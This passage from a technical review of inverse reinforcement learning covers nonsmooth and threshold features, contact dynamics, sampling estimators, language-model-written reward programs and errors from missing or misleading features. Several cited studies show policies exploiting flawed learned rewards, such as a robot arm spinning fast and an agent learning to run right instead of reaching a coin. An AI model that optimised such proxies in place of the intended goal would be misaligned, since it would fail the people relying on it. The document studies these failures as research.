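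The calculations so far assume that the designer knows where the threshold is. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) tried to learn thresholds from demonstrations. They modelled the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions of the feature values, with a kernel that gives similar states similar rewards. An ordinary kernel uses the differences between feature values, so it favours rewards that change smoothly and is poorly suited to rewards that are constant over wide regions and change abruptly between them.

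Their solution was to pass each feature value x through a sigmoid before comparing states:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ)).

Suppose x is the distance to an object, and the sigmoid applied to it has centre m = 3 and scale ℓ = 0.2. Distances of 5 and 9 both become almost exactly 1, so the kernel treats them as the same. Distances of 2.8 and 3.2 become 0.27 and 0.73, so their rewards can differ considerably. The algorithm learned m and ℓ for each sigmoid together with the rewards.

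As the sigmoids became sharper, their centres became harder to adjust. When ℓ is small, a slight change in m changes almost none of the warped values, so the derivative of the likelihood with respect to m falls towards zero. A threshold that is still in the wrong place then stops moving. Levine and colleagues reduced the problem by restarting the optimisation a few times from random settings. Because this derivative is with respect to a reward parameter, a method that learns thresholds can have the same problem even if it never differentiates with respect to states or actions.

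They tested the warped kernel on 32 × 32 grids of coloured objects like those of Rusu and colleagues, where the reward changed at thresholds 3 cells from one colour and 2 cells from another. The learner received only the distances to the nearest object of each colour, which are continuous. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned rewards consistently performed as well as the true one, including on new random grids. A linear maximum entropy reward did worse, and the gap was larger with distances than with binary features. The comparison did not include an unwarped kernel, so it does not show how much the warp helped. Levine and Koltun returned to a smooth kernel for the nonlinear version of their 2012 method.

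### Contacts make the dynamics discontinuous

Smooth features do not guarantee a useful gradient. When an action affects the reward through later states, the local method multiplies the feature's slope by the derivative of the state with respect to the action. Contacts can make that derivative zero or undefined. Le Lidec and colleagues give the example of lifting a cube from the floor. A slight upward force does not move the cube, so the derivative of its height with respect to the force is zero. A smooth reward for height therefore also has zero gradient with respect to the force.

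The gradient is also zero before contact, when a hand has not yet touched the object it will push. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) lists this as one of two basic obstacles to using simulator gradients. The other is that jumps at contact make the gradients wrong. In simulators that model contact as a stiff spring, the errors grow with the spring's stiffness, the impact speed and the time step.

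Banjanin and Burden (2017), in *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, simulated a two-legged body with a smooth cost, the squared error in its final angle plus a squared penalty on force or torque. As they varied the initial angle, the final angle had a kink when the body landed and a jump when it took off. The optimal forces and the optimal cost had the same kink and jump. Without dry friction, these generally occur only when two feet touch or leave the ground at the same instant. Such motions matter for gaits in which several feet land together, because those gaits stay close to them and the cost has a separate smooth piece for each order of landing. Four feet can land in 24 orders, which gives 24³ = 13,824 possible sequences over three strides.

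Park and Levine's simulated runner strikes the ground at every step, so the local method relied on usable derivatives through those contacts as well as on quadratic features. Softening the contacts helps, but Banjanin and Burden warn that behaviour optimised for the softened dynamics may be far from optimal for the real ones. In IRL, if the demonstrator walked on hard ground but the model has soft ground, the fitted weights may shift to compensate.

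*Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training robots that uses both kinds of smoothing. The method scales the contact force with a sigmoid of how far a foot has sunk into the ground. A soft sigmoid lets feet sink in unrealistically, while a steep one makes the derivatives vary wildly. The method uses a steep sigmoid, and at each hard contact it simulates several slightly displaced copies of the robot and averages the results. The sigmoid's slope has to stay finite because averaging derivatives does not generally work across a true jump, as the step example illustrates. The resulting policies worked on a real humanoid robot without further training.

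### Measurements since 2012

The most direct measurements of how jumps affect gradients come from training policies with a known reward. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated the experiments of Suh and colleagues. In simulated tasks with friction or with a paddle hitting a ball, optimisers that relied on averaged derivatives stalled, while those that switched to function values near the jumps kept improving.

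The results were different on two standard simulated robots, even after Onoda and colleagues made the contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. The main problem there was noise in the gradients. The best method combined the two kinds of estimate at each time step, giving more weight to the less noisy one, and adding explicit checks for jumps didn't improve it. Jumps therefore do more harm in some tasks with contacts than in others. However, these experiments concern only slopes. The local likelihood also depends on curvatures, and the one-step example suggests that these are much harder to estimate across a jump.

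Within IRL, the closest measurement is the roundabout study by Wu and colleagues. The minimum distances in their merging features can have kinks, while their free-driving features are averages of squares and have none. On familiar roads, the local method's position error was only slightly larger than the sampling method's in free driving but about twice as large in merging, as one would expect if kinks caused the error. The log likelihoods of the test drives show the opposite pattern. In free driving, they were −662 for the local method and −239 for the sampling method, compared with −595 and −516 in merging, so the gap was much wider where all the features were smooth. The two tasks also differ in their roads, traffic and amount of data. Isolating the effect of kinks would require fitting the same drives twice, once with the minimum distances and once with a smoothed version.

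## Can a reward be recovered without differentiating the features?

Several methods recover a reward using only the features' values, so they work even when the features have jumps or kinks. Unlike the local likelihood method, they evaluate the reward on trajectories the expert did not take, and most of the work is finding enough of those trajectories. Some of these methods still need derivatives later, when a planner uses the reward.

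### Solving the whole problem on a grid

The oldest approach divides the states and actions into finite sets and runs Ziebart and colleagues' backward and forward passes over them. It works with any feature, because each feature is then a stored number for each state and action. According to Byravan and colleagues, a pass takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of states, actions and time steps.

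A robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has 10 million states. If each joint can turn one way, turn the other way or stay still, the arm has 2,187 actions, and a pass over 100 steps takes about 2 trillion operations. Adding ten velocities per joint multiplies this by 10 million. The learner has to repeat the pass every time it changes the weights.

Monfort (2017), in *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control*, reduces the work with an algorithm called SoftStar. Like A* search, it uses an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost to decide which states to explore first. SoftStar explores the likely paths and bounds the error from ignoring the rest. Monfort tested it on the pen strokes of handwritten characters and on professional footballers' decisions with the ball. It makes a large graph faster to search, but someone still has to build a graph that covers the task,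 which is the main difficulty with a seven-joint arm.

### Using a graph to choose the route

Byravan and colleagues built such a graph in 2015, mainly to supply the reference trajectories that local methods lack in a new scene. Local methods improve a path in small steps, so they need a path to start from, and the obstacles may allow several very different ones. If the starting path carries a cup of water over a laptop, small improvements may never move the path around the laptop.

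Their graph covers the arm's postures coarsely. They drew a straight line from the starting posture to the goal, placed 21 points along it, and sampled 210,000 postures around those points, with a wider spread near the middle. They then linked each posture to its 15 nearest neighbours. They did not use the demonstrations to place the postures, since a new scene would not have any. To learn the reward, they replaced each demonstration with the path through the graph that followed it most closely, then fitted the maximum entropy model to these paths. They used roughly 100 binary features. Most marked whether a distance or angle fell within a given range, and one marked whether the hand was above an electronic device.

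Learning the cost needs no derivatives, but planning with it does. Paths through the graph are too jagged for a robot to follow, so an optimiser smooths them by following the slope of the learned cost plus a penalty on acceleration. The learned cost usually has no derivative, so Byravan and colleagues used finite differences, took small steps and weighted smoothness heavily. The table shows the results for carrying a cup upright without passing over electronic devices.

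| Method | Path points in collision (%) | Average tilt (degrees) | Path points above a device (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Standard planner that only avoids obstacles | 12.9 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Cheapest path through the graph | 12.8 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| Optimiser, starting from the cheapest graph path | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Optimiser, starting from random paths | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
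| Optimiser, starting from 25 sampled graph paths | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

The optimiser did best when it started from several graph paths and kept the lowest-cost result. Starting from random paths did almost as well, and better than starting from only the lowest-cost graph path. In this task, trying several starting points seems to have mattered more than using the graph to choose them.

The graph mattered more for learning. Byravan and colleagues also tried to learn without it, by adjusting the weights to match the feature totals of the optimiser's paths to those of the demonstrations, but neither of their two versions converged. They expected Levine and Koltun's method to have similar trouble but did not run it. That method learns without planning any paths, so the result may not apply to it.

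A coarse graph also loses detail. In an earlier version, *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration*, Byravan, Montfort and colleagues smoothed the graph paths with a learned quadratic cost. With smoothing, the arm carried a can successfully in 66 per cent of held-out scenes, compared with 45 per cent without it. They suspected that the graph had too few postures to represent small changes in tilt. The graph must be rebuilt for every new start and goal.

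### Estimating the partition function from samples

Sampling methods need neither a grid nor a graph. They run some policy, record the feature totals of the resulting trajectories, and estimate the partition function from those. Suppose the policy produces trajectory τ_j with probability density q(τ_j). Define the importance weight

v_j = exp(w·F(τ_j)) / q(τ_j).

Dividing by q corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory, so the average of the v_j estimates Z(w). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that this estimate is right on average as long as the policy can produce every trajectory. The gradient of the log likelihood becomes

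demonstrated feature totals − Σ v_j F(τ_j) / Σ v_j.

Like the exact gradient, this needs no derivatives of the features.

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) showed that the learner does not need to know the dynamics either. When transitions are random, the probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities. The transition probabilities appear in both the model and q, so they cancel in the importance weight. Only the action probabilities remain, and the learner knows those because it chose the policy.

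Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racetrack with three binary features: one for the finish line, one for leaving the track, and one that always equals 1. The method learned a reward close to the true one from ten demonstrations and the trajectories of a driver who acted at random. On a grid of 2,500 cells, ten random trajectories were enough. A maximum entropy learner that first had to estimate the dynamics from samples failed to learn that the goal was valuable, and its policies earned an average reward of zero.

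Sampling works in the one-step example despite the jump at the threshold of 0.4. In that example, nine out of ten demonstrations passed the threshold, and the exact weight was 2.84. If we sample 100 actions from an agent whose reward depends only on effort, the estimated weight is about 2.84, with a standard error of 0.21.

### Why the estimates can be unreliable

If the threshold moves to 3 and nine demonstrations out of ten still pass it, the exact weight is 8.8. An agent that cares only about effort passes it about once in 740 tries, so with 100 samples from that agent, there is an 87 per cent chance that none passes. In that case the estimated feature total is zero whatever the weight, the gradient stays at 0.9, and the weight grows without limit. If half the samples instead come from a normal distribution centred on 3, the estimated weight is about 8.8, with a standard error of roughly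 0.3.

*X-MEN* (2022) gives the general formula. Let p be the probability of a trajectory under the current reward, and μ the expected feature total. With n samples, the variance of the estimated total is

(E_q[F² (p/q)²] − μ²) / n,

which is large when the policy rarely produces the trajectories that the reward favours.

Long trajectories make this worse, because p/q is a product of one ratio per step. Suppose the squared ratio averages 1.1 at each step and the steps are independent. Over 100 steps, the square of p/q averages about 13,800, so the learner needs thousands of times more samples than if it could sample from the model itself.

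Researchers have chosen the sampling policy in several ways. Boularias and colleagues sampled actions uniformly. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, 2013) sampled near the demonstrations and called their method path integral IRL. This keeps the samples relevant but provides little information about the reward elsewhere. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, 2011) fitted the weights to a fixed set of samples, added the best trajectory under the fitted cost, and repeated. Mehrdad and colleagues also adjusted how much each trajectory counts towards the partition function, so the learner does not have to keep every trajectory.

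For driving, Wu and colleagues needed only a set of plausible trajectories, generated once in advance, to beat the local method. Listing plausible trajectories beforehand is harder for a robot arm that touches objects.

### Guided cost learning

The best policy to sample from is the one the learner is trying to find, in which each trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(reward). Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore learn the policy and the reward together. They sample trajectories from the current policy, update the reward with all the samples collected so far, improve the policy under the new reward, and repeat. Because the samples come from many policies, q is the average of those policies' densities. (They write the reward as a cost, which is the same thing with the opposite sign.)

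Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the samples when they used small batches. Otherwise the objective frequently became unbounded, as in the example with the threshold at 3. The density that produced the demonstrations is unknown, so they approximated it by fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations.

They also tested whether the importance weights are necessary, since both Kalakrishnan and colleagues and Aghasadeghi and Bretl had suggested leaving them out. In a simple moving-point problem with a known answer, the version without weights recovered the average trajectory but greatly overestimated how much the trajectories varied. That variation determines the scale of the reward in the maximum entropy model, so misestimating it also makes the reward wrong.

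### The policy optimiser still needs derivatives

Guided cost learning estimates its gradient without differentiating the cost with respect to states or actions, but its policy optimiser does use those derivatives. The optimiser, from Levine and Abbeel's *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, fits linear dynamics to the samples, replaces the cost with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature, and then runs a backward pass like the one in the local likelihood method. *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2017) states explicitly that this type of optimiser requires a twice-differentiable cost.

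The optimiser tolerates jumps in the dynamics. If some samples touch a table and others miss it, the fitted dynamics average the two cases in proportion to how often each occurs. The cost function is not averaged this way. With a step feature, the reward update would still work for the existing samples, but the cost would have no slope to guide the optimiser towards the threshold, so new samples would reach it only by chance.

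Finn and colleagues' cost suits this optimiser well. A piecewise-linear neural network processes the state, and the cost is the squared length of a linear function of the network's outputs, plus a penalty on torque. The cost is therefore a convex quadratic within each linear piece, although it can have kinks where pieces meet.

A different optimiser would avoid the derivatives. Path integral policy improvement runs the policy several times and shifts it towards the actions that led to lower costs. It works with any cost function but needs many more samples than the quadratic method. Chebotar and colleagues compare the two methods and combine them, using the quadratic method for the part of the cost it can represent and sampling for the rest. Guided cost learning with such an optimiser could handle step features, but would need more time on the robot.

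Finn and colleagues tested their method on a real robot. With it, the robot placed a dish in a rack in every trial, while with relative entropy IRL it never succeeded. When the task was pouring almonds into a cup, the success rate was 84.7 per cent with their method and 10 per cent with relative entropy IRL. But when they discarded the pouring policy and trained a new one on the finished reward, success fell to 34 per cent. They attribute this to the choice of samples, which makes the learned reward accurate only locally. The method can therefore produce a good policy but a reward that works poorly for training a new one.

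### Rewards written as program code

A reward can also be a short computer program, which may contain conditions such as "if the door is open, return 100". A gradient can tune the numbers in a program, but it cannot add a missing condition or replace a wrong one. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write and revise the program.

The language model first reads some expert trajectories and some random ones, and writes a set of Python functions that should give high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others. GRACE scores each function r with

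average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states,

where D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π) and π is the probability that the learner's policy gives to the action. D is an estimate of the chance that a state came from the expert. For example, if π is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives D = 0.21. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that training a classifier of this form on whole trajectories is equivalent to guided cost learning.

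GRACE then improves the functions by evolutionary search. It picks functions at random, favouring those with high scores, and gives the language model each one's code and states that the function scored badly. The model returns a revised function, and GRACE keeps the best of the old and new functions. With 20 functions and 100 rounds, this takes 2,000 language model calls, the average Sapora and colleagues report for each of their simulated robots.

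Next, a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy on the best function. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, so it uses only the reward's values. The trained policy's trajectories join the non-expert examples, where they expose behaviour the function wrongly rewards. For the simulated robots, Sapora and colleagues did this ten times.

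The table gives the average true reward over five runs on four robots in the MuJoCo simulator. GAIL and AIRL are established methods that train a neural network to distinguish expert behaviour from the learner's. AIRL also extracts a reward from the network.

| Robot | PPO with the true reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
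|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 ± 54 | 2,143 ± 80 | 2,106 ± 76 | 1,902 ± 183 | 2,056 ± 92 | 2,028 ± 82 |
| Walker | 2,675 ± 292 | 2,072 ± 576 | 2,229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1,982 ± 101 | 2,108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6,239 ± 237 | 5,707 ± 210 | 6,085 ± 804 | 3,871 ± 408 | 5,521 ± 674 | 4,308 ± 306 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 ± 302 | 5,809 ± 106 | 5,921 ± 301 | 4,772 ± 251 | 6,521 ± 337 | 6,512 ± 291 |

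GRACE came within 5 per cent of the result obtained with the true reward on Hopper, and beat GAIL with 10 demonstrations on every robot. On Walker, its differences from GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations were small compared with the spread between runs. On Humanoid, it did clearly worse than both, although Sapora and colleagues write that it matches or outperforms the other methods on all tasks. They suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state. Much stronger language models are now available, so this weakness may have shrunk.

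### What the programs look like

People can read these programs, but the comments are not always right. In the published reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, a comment describes a bonus for negative values of the first two state variables, but the line below it adds 2 × min(0, x), which penalises them. Other lines penalise positive values, so the program favours values near zero. A reader can find this mistake by checking the code, but finding a similar one in a neural network would be much harder.

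The Hopper program is continuous. It is a sum of terms such as 3 × max(0, x), so the reward is linear in its features, which have kinks. The language model chose both the features and the weights, but a sampling method could have fitted the weights using gradients. Sapora and colleagues suggest a related combination for future work, a program containing a small neural network that can be trained with gradients.

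Other programs do contain jumps. In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, one program gives a reward of 100 when the agent reaches the right object and 1/(1 + d) otherwise, where d is the distance to that object. With eight expert trajectories per task, GRACE found functions that perfectly separated expert states from other states in held-out data.

Perfect separation did not guarantee good behaviour. Sapora and colleagues created three new BabyAI tasks that a language model could not have seen in training. In one, the agent must open the door that matches the colour of a key. Policies trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for policies trained on the true reward. The examples can also miss part of the goal. In a task with two doors, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order in which the agent should open them. An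 example of an agent opening them in the wrong order would correct this.

### When a correct reward is hard to learn from

In the two-door task, the agent also sometimes got stuck partway even when the reward was correct, a problem that better examples could not solve. PPO does not need derivatives, but it cannot learn from a reward that is the same everywhere the agent has been. If the reward jumps only at the goal, the agent has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything.

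Sapora and colleagues added a step for such cases. They gave the language model complete expert trajectories, with the current reward at each state, and asked it to rewrite the reward function so that the reward rose steadily along them. In the two-door task, this greatly improved the speed of learning and the final success rate. Finn and colleagues had used a similar idea in guided cost learning, adding a penalty whenever the cost failed to fall steadily along a demonstration. Both methods assume that the expert makes steady progress, which is false if the expert has to step back to get round an obstacle.

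Rewarding progress can also change which behaviour is best, since an agent may earn more by staying near the goal than by finishing. The BabyAI program above avoids this. The agent cannot stand on the object, so the distance is at least 1 and waiting beside it earns at most 0.5 per step. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so waiting earns no more than 50, while reaching the object earns 100. If episodes lasted 300 steps, waiting could earn up to 150 under the same program, more than reaching the object.

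## What goes wrong when hand-built features leave something out?

A linear reward can depend only on the quantities in its feature list. If the expert cares about something else, the fitting procedure adjusts the weights on the listed features to account for that preference.

The four driving trajectories from the first section show how this happens. A and C each spend 3 seconds in the right lane, and B spends 1. Only C has a near miss, and D is the same as A except for a violent swerve. Suppose a driver cares only about avoiding swerves, so takes A, B and C equally often and never takes D. With right-lane time and near misses as the only features, the maximum entropy fit gives right-lane time a weight of −0.35 and near misses a weight of +0.69. These weights match both demonstrated totals exactly, but they wrongly imply that the driver likes near misses. This happens because D is a right-lane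 trajectory without a near miss, so avoiding it lowers the average right-lane time and raises the average number of near misses.

### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much a learner can lose in this way. The true reward is w*·f(s), where the weight vector w* has length 1. The learner observes A f(s) instead of f(s), where the matrix A may select some of the true features or mix them together. If the feature expectations of two policies differ by a vector v with Av = 0, the learner cannot tell the policies apart, but their true rewards differ by w*·v. The vectors with Av = 0 form the kernel of A. The teaching risk is

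ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w*·v for v in the kernel with length at most 1.

This equals the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel. It is 0 if the learner's features can express the true reward, and 1 if they capture none of it.

Their example has five cells in a row, with true weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling to length 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The learner's only feature marks the middle cell. The kernel contains every vector with a zero in the middle position, including w*, so the risk is 1. The table gives discounted totals for four policies, using the unscaled weights and a discount factor of 0.9.

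| Policy | Visits to the middle cell | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 0.54 | 6.2 |
| Go left, then alternate between cells 1 and 2 | 0.54 | −6.2 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.1 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 2 | 4.65 | −2.1 |

The first policy is the best, but the learner cannot distinguish it from its mirror image, so a teacher who demonstrates it may produce a learner that earns −6.2. Demonstrating the third policy is safer, because the only other deterministic policy that matches it earns −2.1.

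Revealing the last cell adds a second row to A. The kernel then covers only cells 1, 2 and 4, whose weights make up 1.5 of the total squared length of 2.5. The risk therefore falls to √0.6, or about 0.77. Revealing the first cell as well would lower the risk to 0.45.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε, measured in its own features. Haug and colleagues prove that the true rewards of the two policies then differ by less than

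ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam.

The first term comes from imperfect imitation of what the learner can observe. The factor σ(A) is the smallest amount by which A stretches any vector at right angles to the kernel, so a small σ(A) means a large true difference can look small to the learner. The second term comes from what the learner cannot observe. In this term, diam is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. A better fit shrinks only the first term, so shrinking the second requires different features.

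The bound can be nearly exact or far too pessimistic. With only the middle cell visible, the best policy and its mirror image differ by 12.4 in true reward, and a version of the bound that uses the distance between these two policies gives 13.1. Once the learner can observe the last cell, an exact match to the best policy guarantees zero loss, because no other policy visits that cell as often, but the risk is still 0.77.

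Feature coding matters too. If the learner's only feature is the cell's number, from 1 to 5, the true reward is half that number minus a constant. An exact match again guarantees the teacher's performance, but the risk is 0.90 because the formula counts the constant as a real difference. Numbering the cells from −2 to 2 makes the risk zero.

More demonstrations do not compensate for a missing feature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the mismatch between the expert's trajectories and the model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log ratio of the expert's probability to the model's, averaged over the expert's trajectories. For a linear reward fitted to n demonstrations, they show that the divergence is at most that of the best fit the features allow, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the first section, the model split A's 70 per cent evenly between A and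 D, although the driver never took D. That adds 0.7 log 2, or about 0.49, to the divergence, however many drives the learner records. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add that copying the expert's actions may be the better choice if a simple policy describes the expert well but no reward in the chosen features does.

### Adding features one at a time

Haug and colleagues tested the teaching risk on 20 × 20 grids divided into 100 blocks, with one indicator feature per block. They gave learners random matrices A with 1 to 100 rows and trained them with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Performance varied less as the risk fell. However, many high-risk learners also did well, and Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative. High-risk learners did better with little discounting, because finding one distant rewarding block was then enough to do well.

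In a second experiment, a teacher revealed one feature per round from a list of 70, always choosing the one that lowered the risk most. Over 100 random grids, this worked consistently better than revealing features at random. It did almost as well as choosing the feature that would most improve the learner's next policy. That method takes far longer because the teacher has to train a learner for every candidate feature. On a smaller grid with a few valuable blocks and a few obstacles, the teacher mostly revealed those blocks and obstacles first.

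The teacher needs to know w* to calculate the risk. Someone who knows w* could state the reward, so Haug and colleagues assume the teacher can reveal only certain features, perhaps because each requires a sensor. A designer who is still trying to learn what the expert wants cannot calculate the risk.

### Features that match the reward by accident

Adding features can do harm in practice, because an irrelevant feature may happen to vary with the reward in the training data. The size of the kernel of A doesn't reflect this harm, since adding a row to A never enlarges the kernel.

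In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks. They trained neural network rewards on 52,326 pairwise comparisons of trajectories, rather than on demonstrations, then trained a policy on each reward.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
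|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each learned reward scored the worse policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the policy optimiser did not cause the failure. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the spinning arm moved much faster than anything in the data, and the speed term dominated the learned reward. Performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features.

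Removing them did not help with feeding, because the misleading feature in that task was relevant. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance to the mouth equals its absolute value. The network learned to reduce the signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon passes behind the person's head. A designer could have prevented this error by supplying the absolute distance.

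Missing features hurt performance at least as much. In another feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent when the reward network could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, so a reward may need features that the policy does not. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network helped, but adding a feature that indicated whether the robot had completed a scratch greatly improved performance.

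Maximum entropy methods have some protection against the spinning arm. If their current weights favour speed, the model predicts faster movement than the demonstrations show, and the gradient lowers the weight on speed. A network trained on a fixed set of comparisons does not get this correction. The protection fails when two features always occur together in the training environment. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn the goal of running right instead of reaching the coin.

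### A milder result from 2026

Feature errors do not always do this much harm. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) simulated a building with eight zones. One agent controls the heating and cooling. A second agent chooses the insulation and airflow, and uses IRL to infer the first agent's reward so that it can predict how that agent will react. The table gives the second agent's average return, where less negative is better.

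| Features used to infer the first agent's reward | Return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| Products of two zones' temperatures missing | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Two irrelevant products added | −131.8 |
| Five irrelevant products added | −130.9 |
| Reaction of the first agent ignored | −153.2 |

Varying the insulation and airflow probably helped, because each change alters the dynamics, and features that move together in one version of the building may vary independently in the next. It probably also helped that the method discards combinations of features that the data barely determine. When Kusaka and colleagues fixed the three least-exercised weights at wrong values, the return was still −129.9. These returns measure how useful the inferred reward was for one purpose, and a reward can be good enough for that but wrong elsewhere. Each condition had only three to five runs.

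### Noticing that a feature is missing

Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero and the set of attainable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. In finite tasks this set has corners, which is why the best policy in the five-cell example is also optimal for a reward on the last cell alone. Still, an expert who cares about a missing feature will often look suboptimal to the learner, which can be a sign that the feature is missing.

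Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a detector on this idea. They model the probability of a trajectory x as proportional to

exp(−β θ·Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) contains the feature totals, θ is a vector of cost weights with length 1, and β measures how consistently the person acts on those weights. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ, and if β is low for every θ, they conclude that the features cannot explain the behaviour. Fixing the length of θ is necessary because doubling θ and halving β would give the same probabilities.

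In the driving example, β is the length of the fitted weight vector. With all four trajectories available, β is 1.28 for the driver who took A, B and C 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and 0.78 for the driver who cared only about swerving. The second value is lower but well above zero, because the available features partly accounted for the missing preference.

Bobu and colleagues tested the detector with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β on the correct weights. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and when people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low for all weights.

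Two further tests showed the method's limits. With a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were avoiding the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a single demonstration often produced a low β even though the robot had the relevant feature. That feature summed the distance to the table over the whole path, so the optimal motion was to drop straight to table height, but people lowered the cup gradually. A low β can therefore also mean that a feature has the wrong shape or that the demonstrator is clumsy. Pooling all 12 demonstrations recovered the correct weights in the table task, but only reduced the false confidence about the laptop.

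The same idea works for corrections, where a person pushes the robot as it moves. Here the estimate is

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)),

where u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. If u* has size 2, a push of size 2.5 gives a β about 43 times as high as a push of size 10. The harder push was probably aimed at something the robot has no feature for.

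In a study with another 12 people, a robot that discounted corrections that its features explained poorly ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the relevant feature was missing, and did no worse when it was present. However, this only kept the robot from learning the wrong thing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which introduced the method for corrections, leaves identifying the missing feature to future work.

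A demonstrator can also fail to pay attention to a feature that is on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β and sets it low if the demonstrator seems to have neglected that feature in the first demonstrations. The robot then requests new demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, and the learner gives those features a high β in the new demonstrations.

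### Wrong assumptions about the expert

These detectors rely on a model of how people act on their preferences, and that model can be wrong too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that the usual models of noisily optimal behaviour are too simple to describe people and may cause systematic errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, calculated how large the errors can be. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order.

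They first show that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can correspond to a distance of almost 1. This can happen when preferences are weak. Suppose a driver chooses between two lanes, and the right lane is worth either 0.01 more or 0.01 less than the left. Under the model, the driver picks the right lane 50.25 per cent of the time in the first case and 49.75 per cent in the second, so opposite preferences produce nearly the same behaviour.

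Their second result concerns the discount factor γ. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. This is called potential shaping, and the learner cannot rule it out from the data. If the expert's discount factor is 0.900 but the learner assumes 0.901, the added reward can change the optimal behaviour, because 0.001 Φ(s′) is left over. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh the true reward. An error in the assumed dynamics has a similar effect. An error in β does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the reward.

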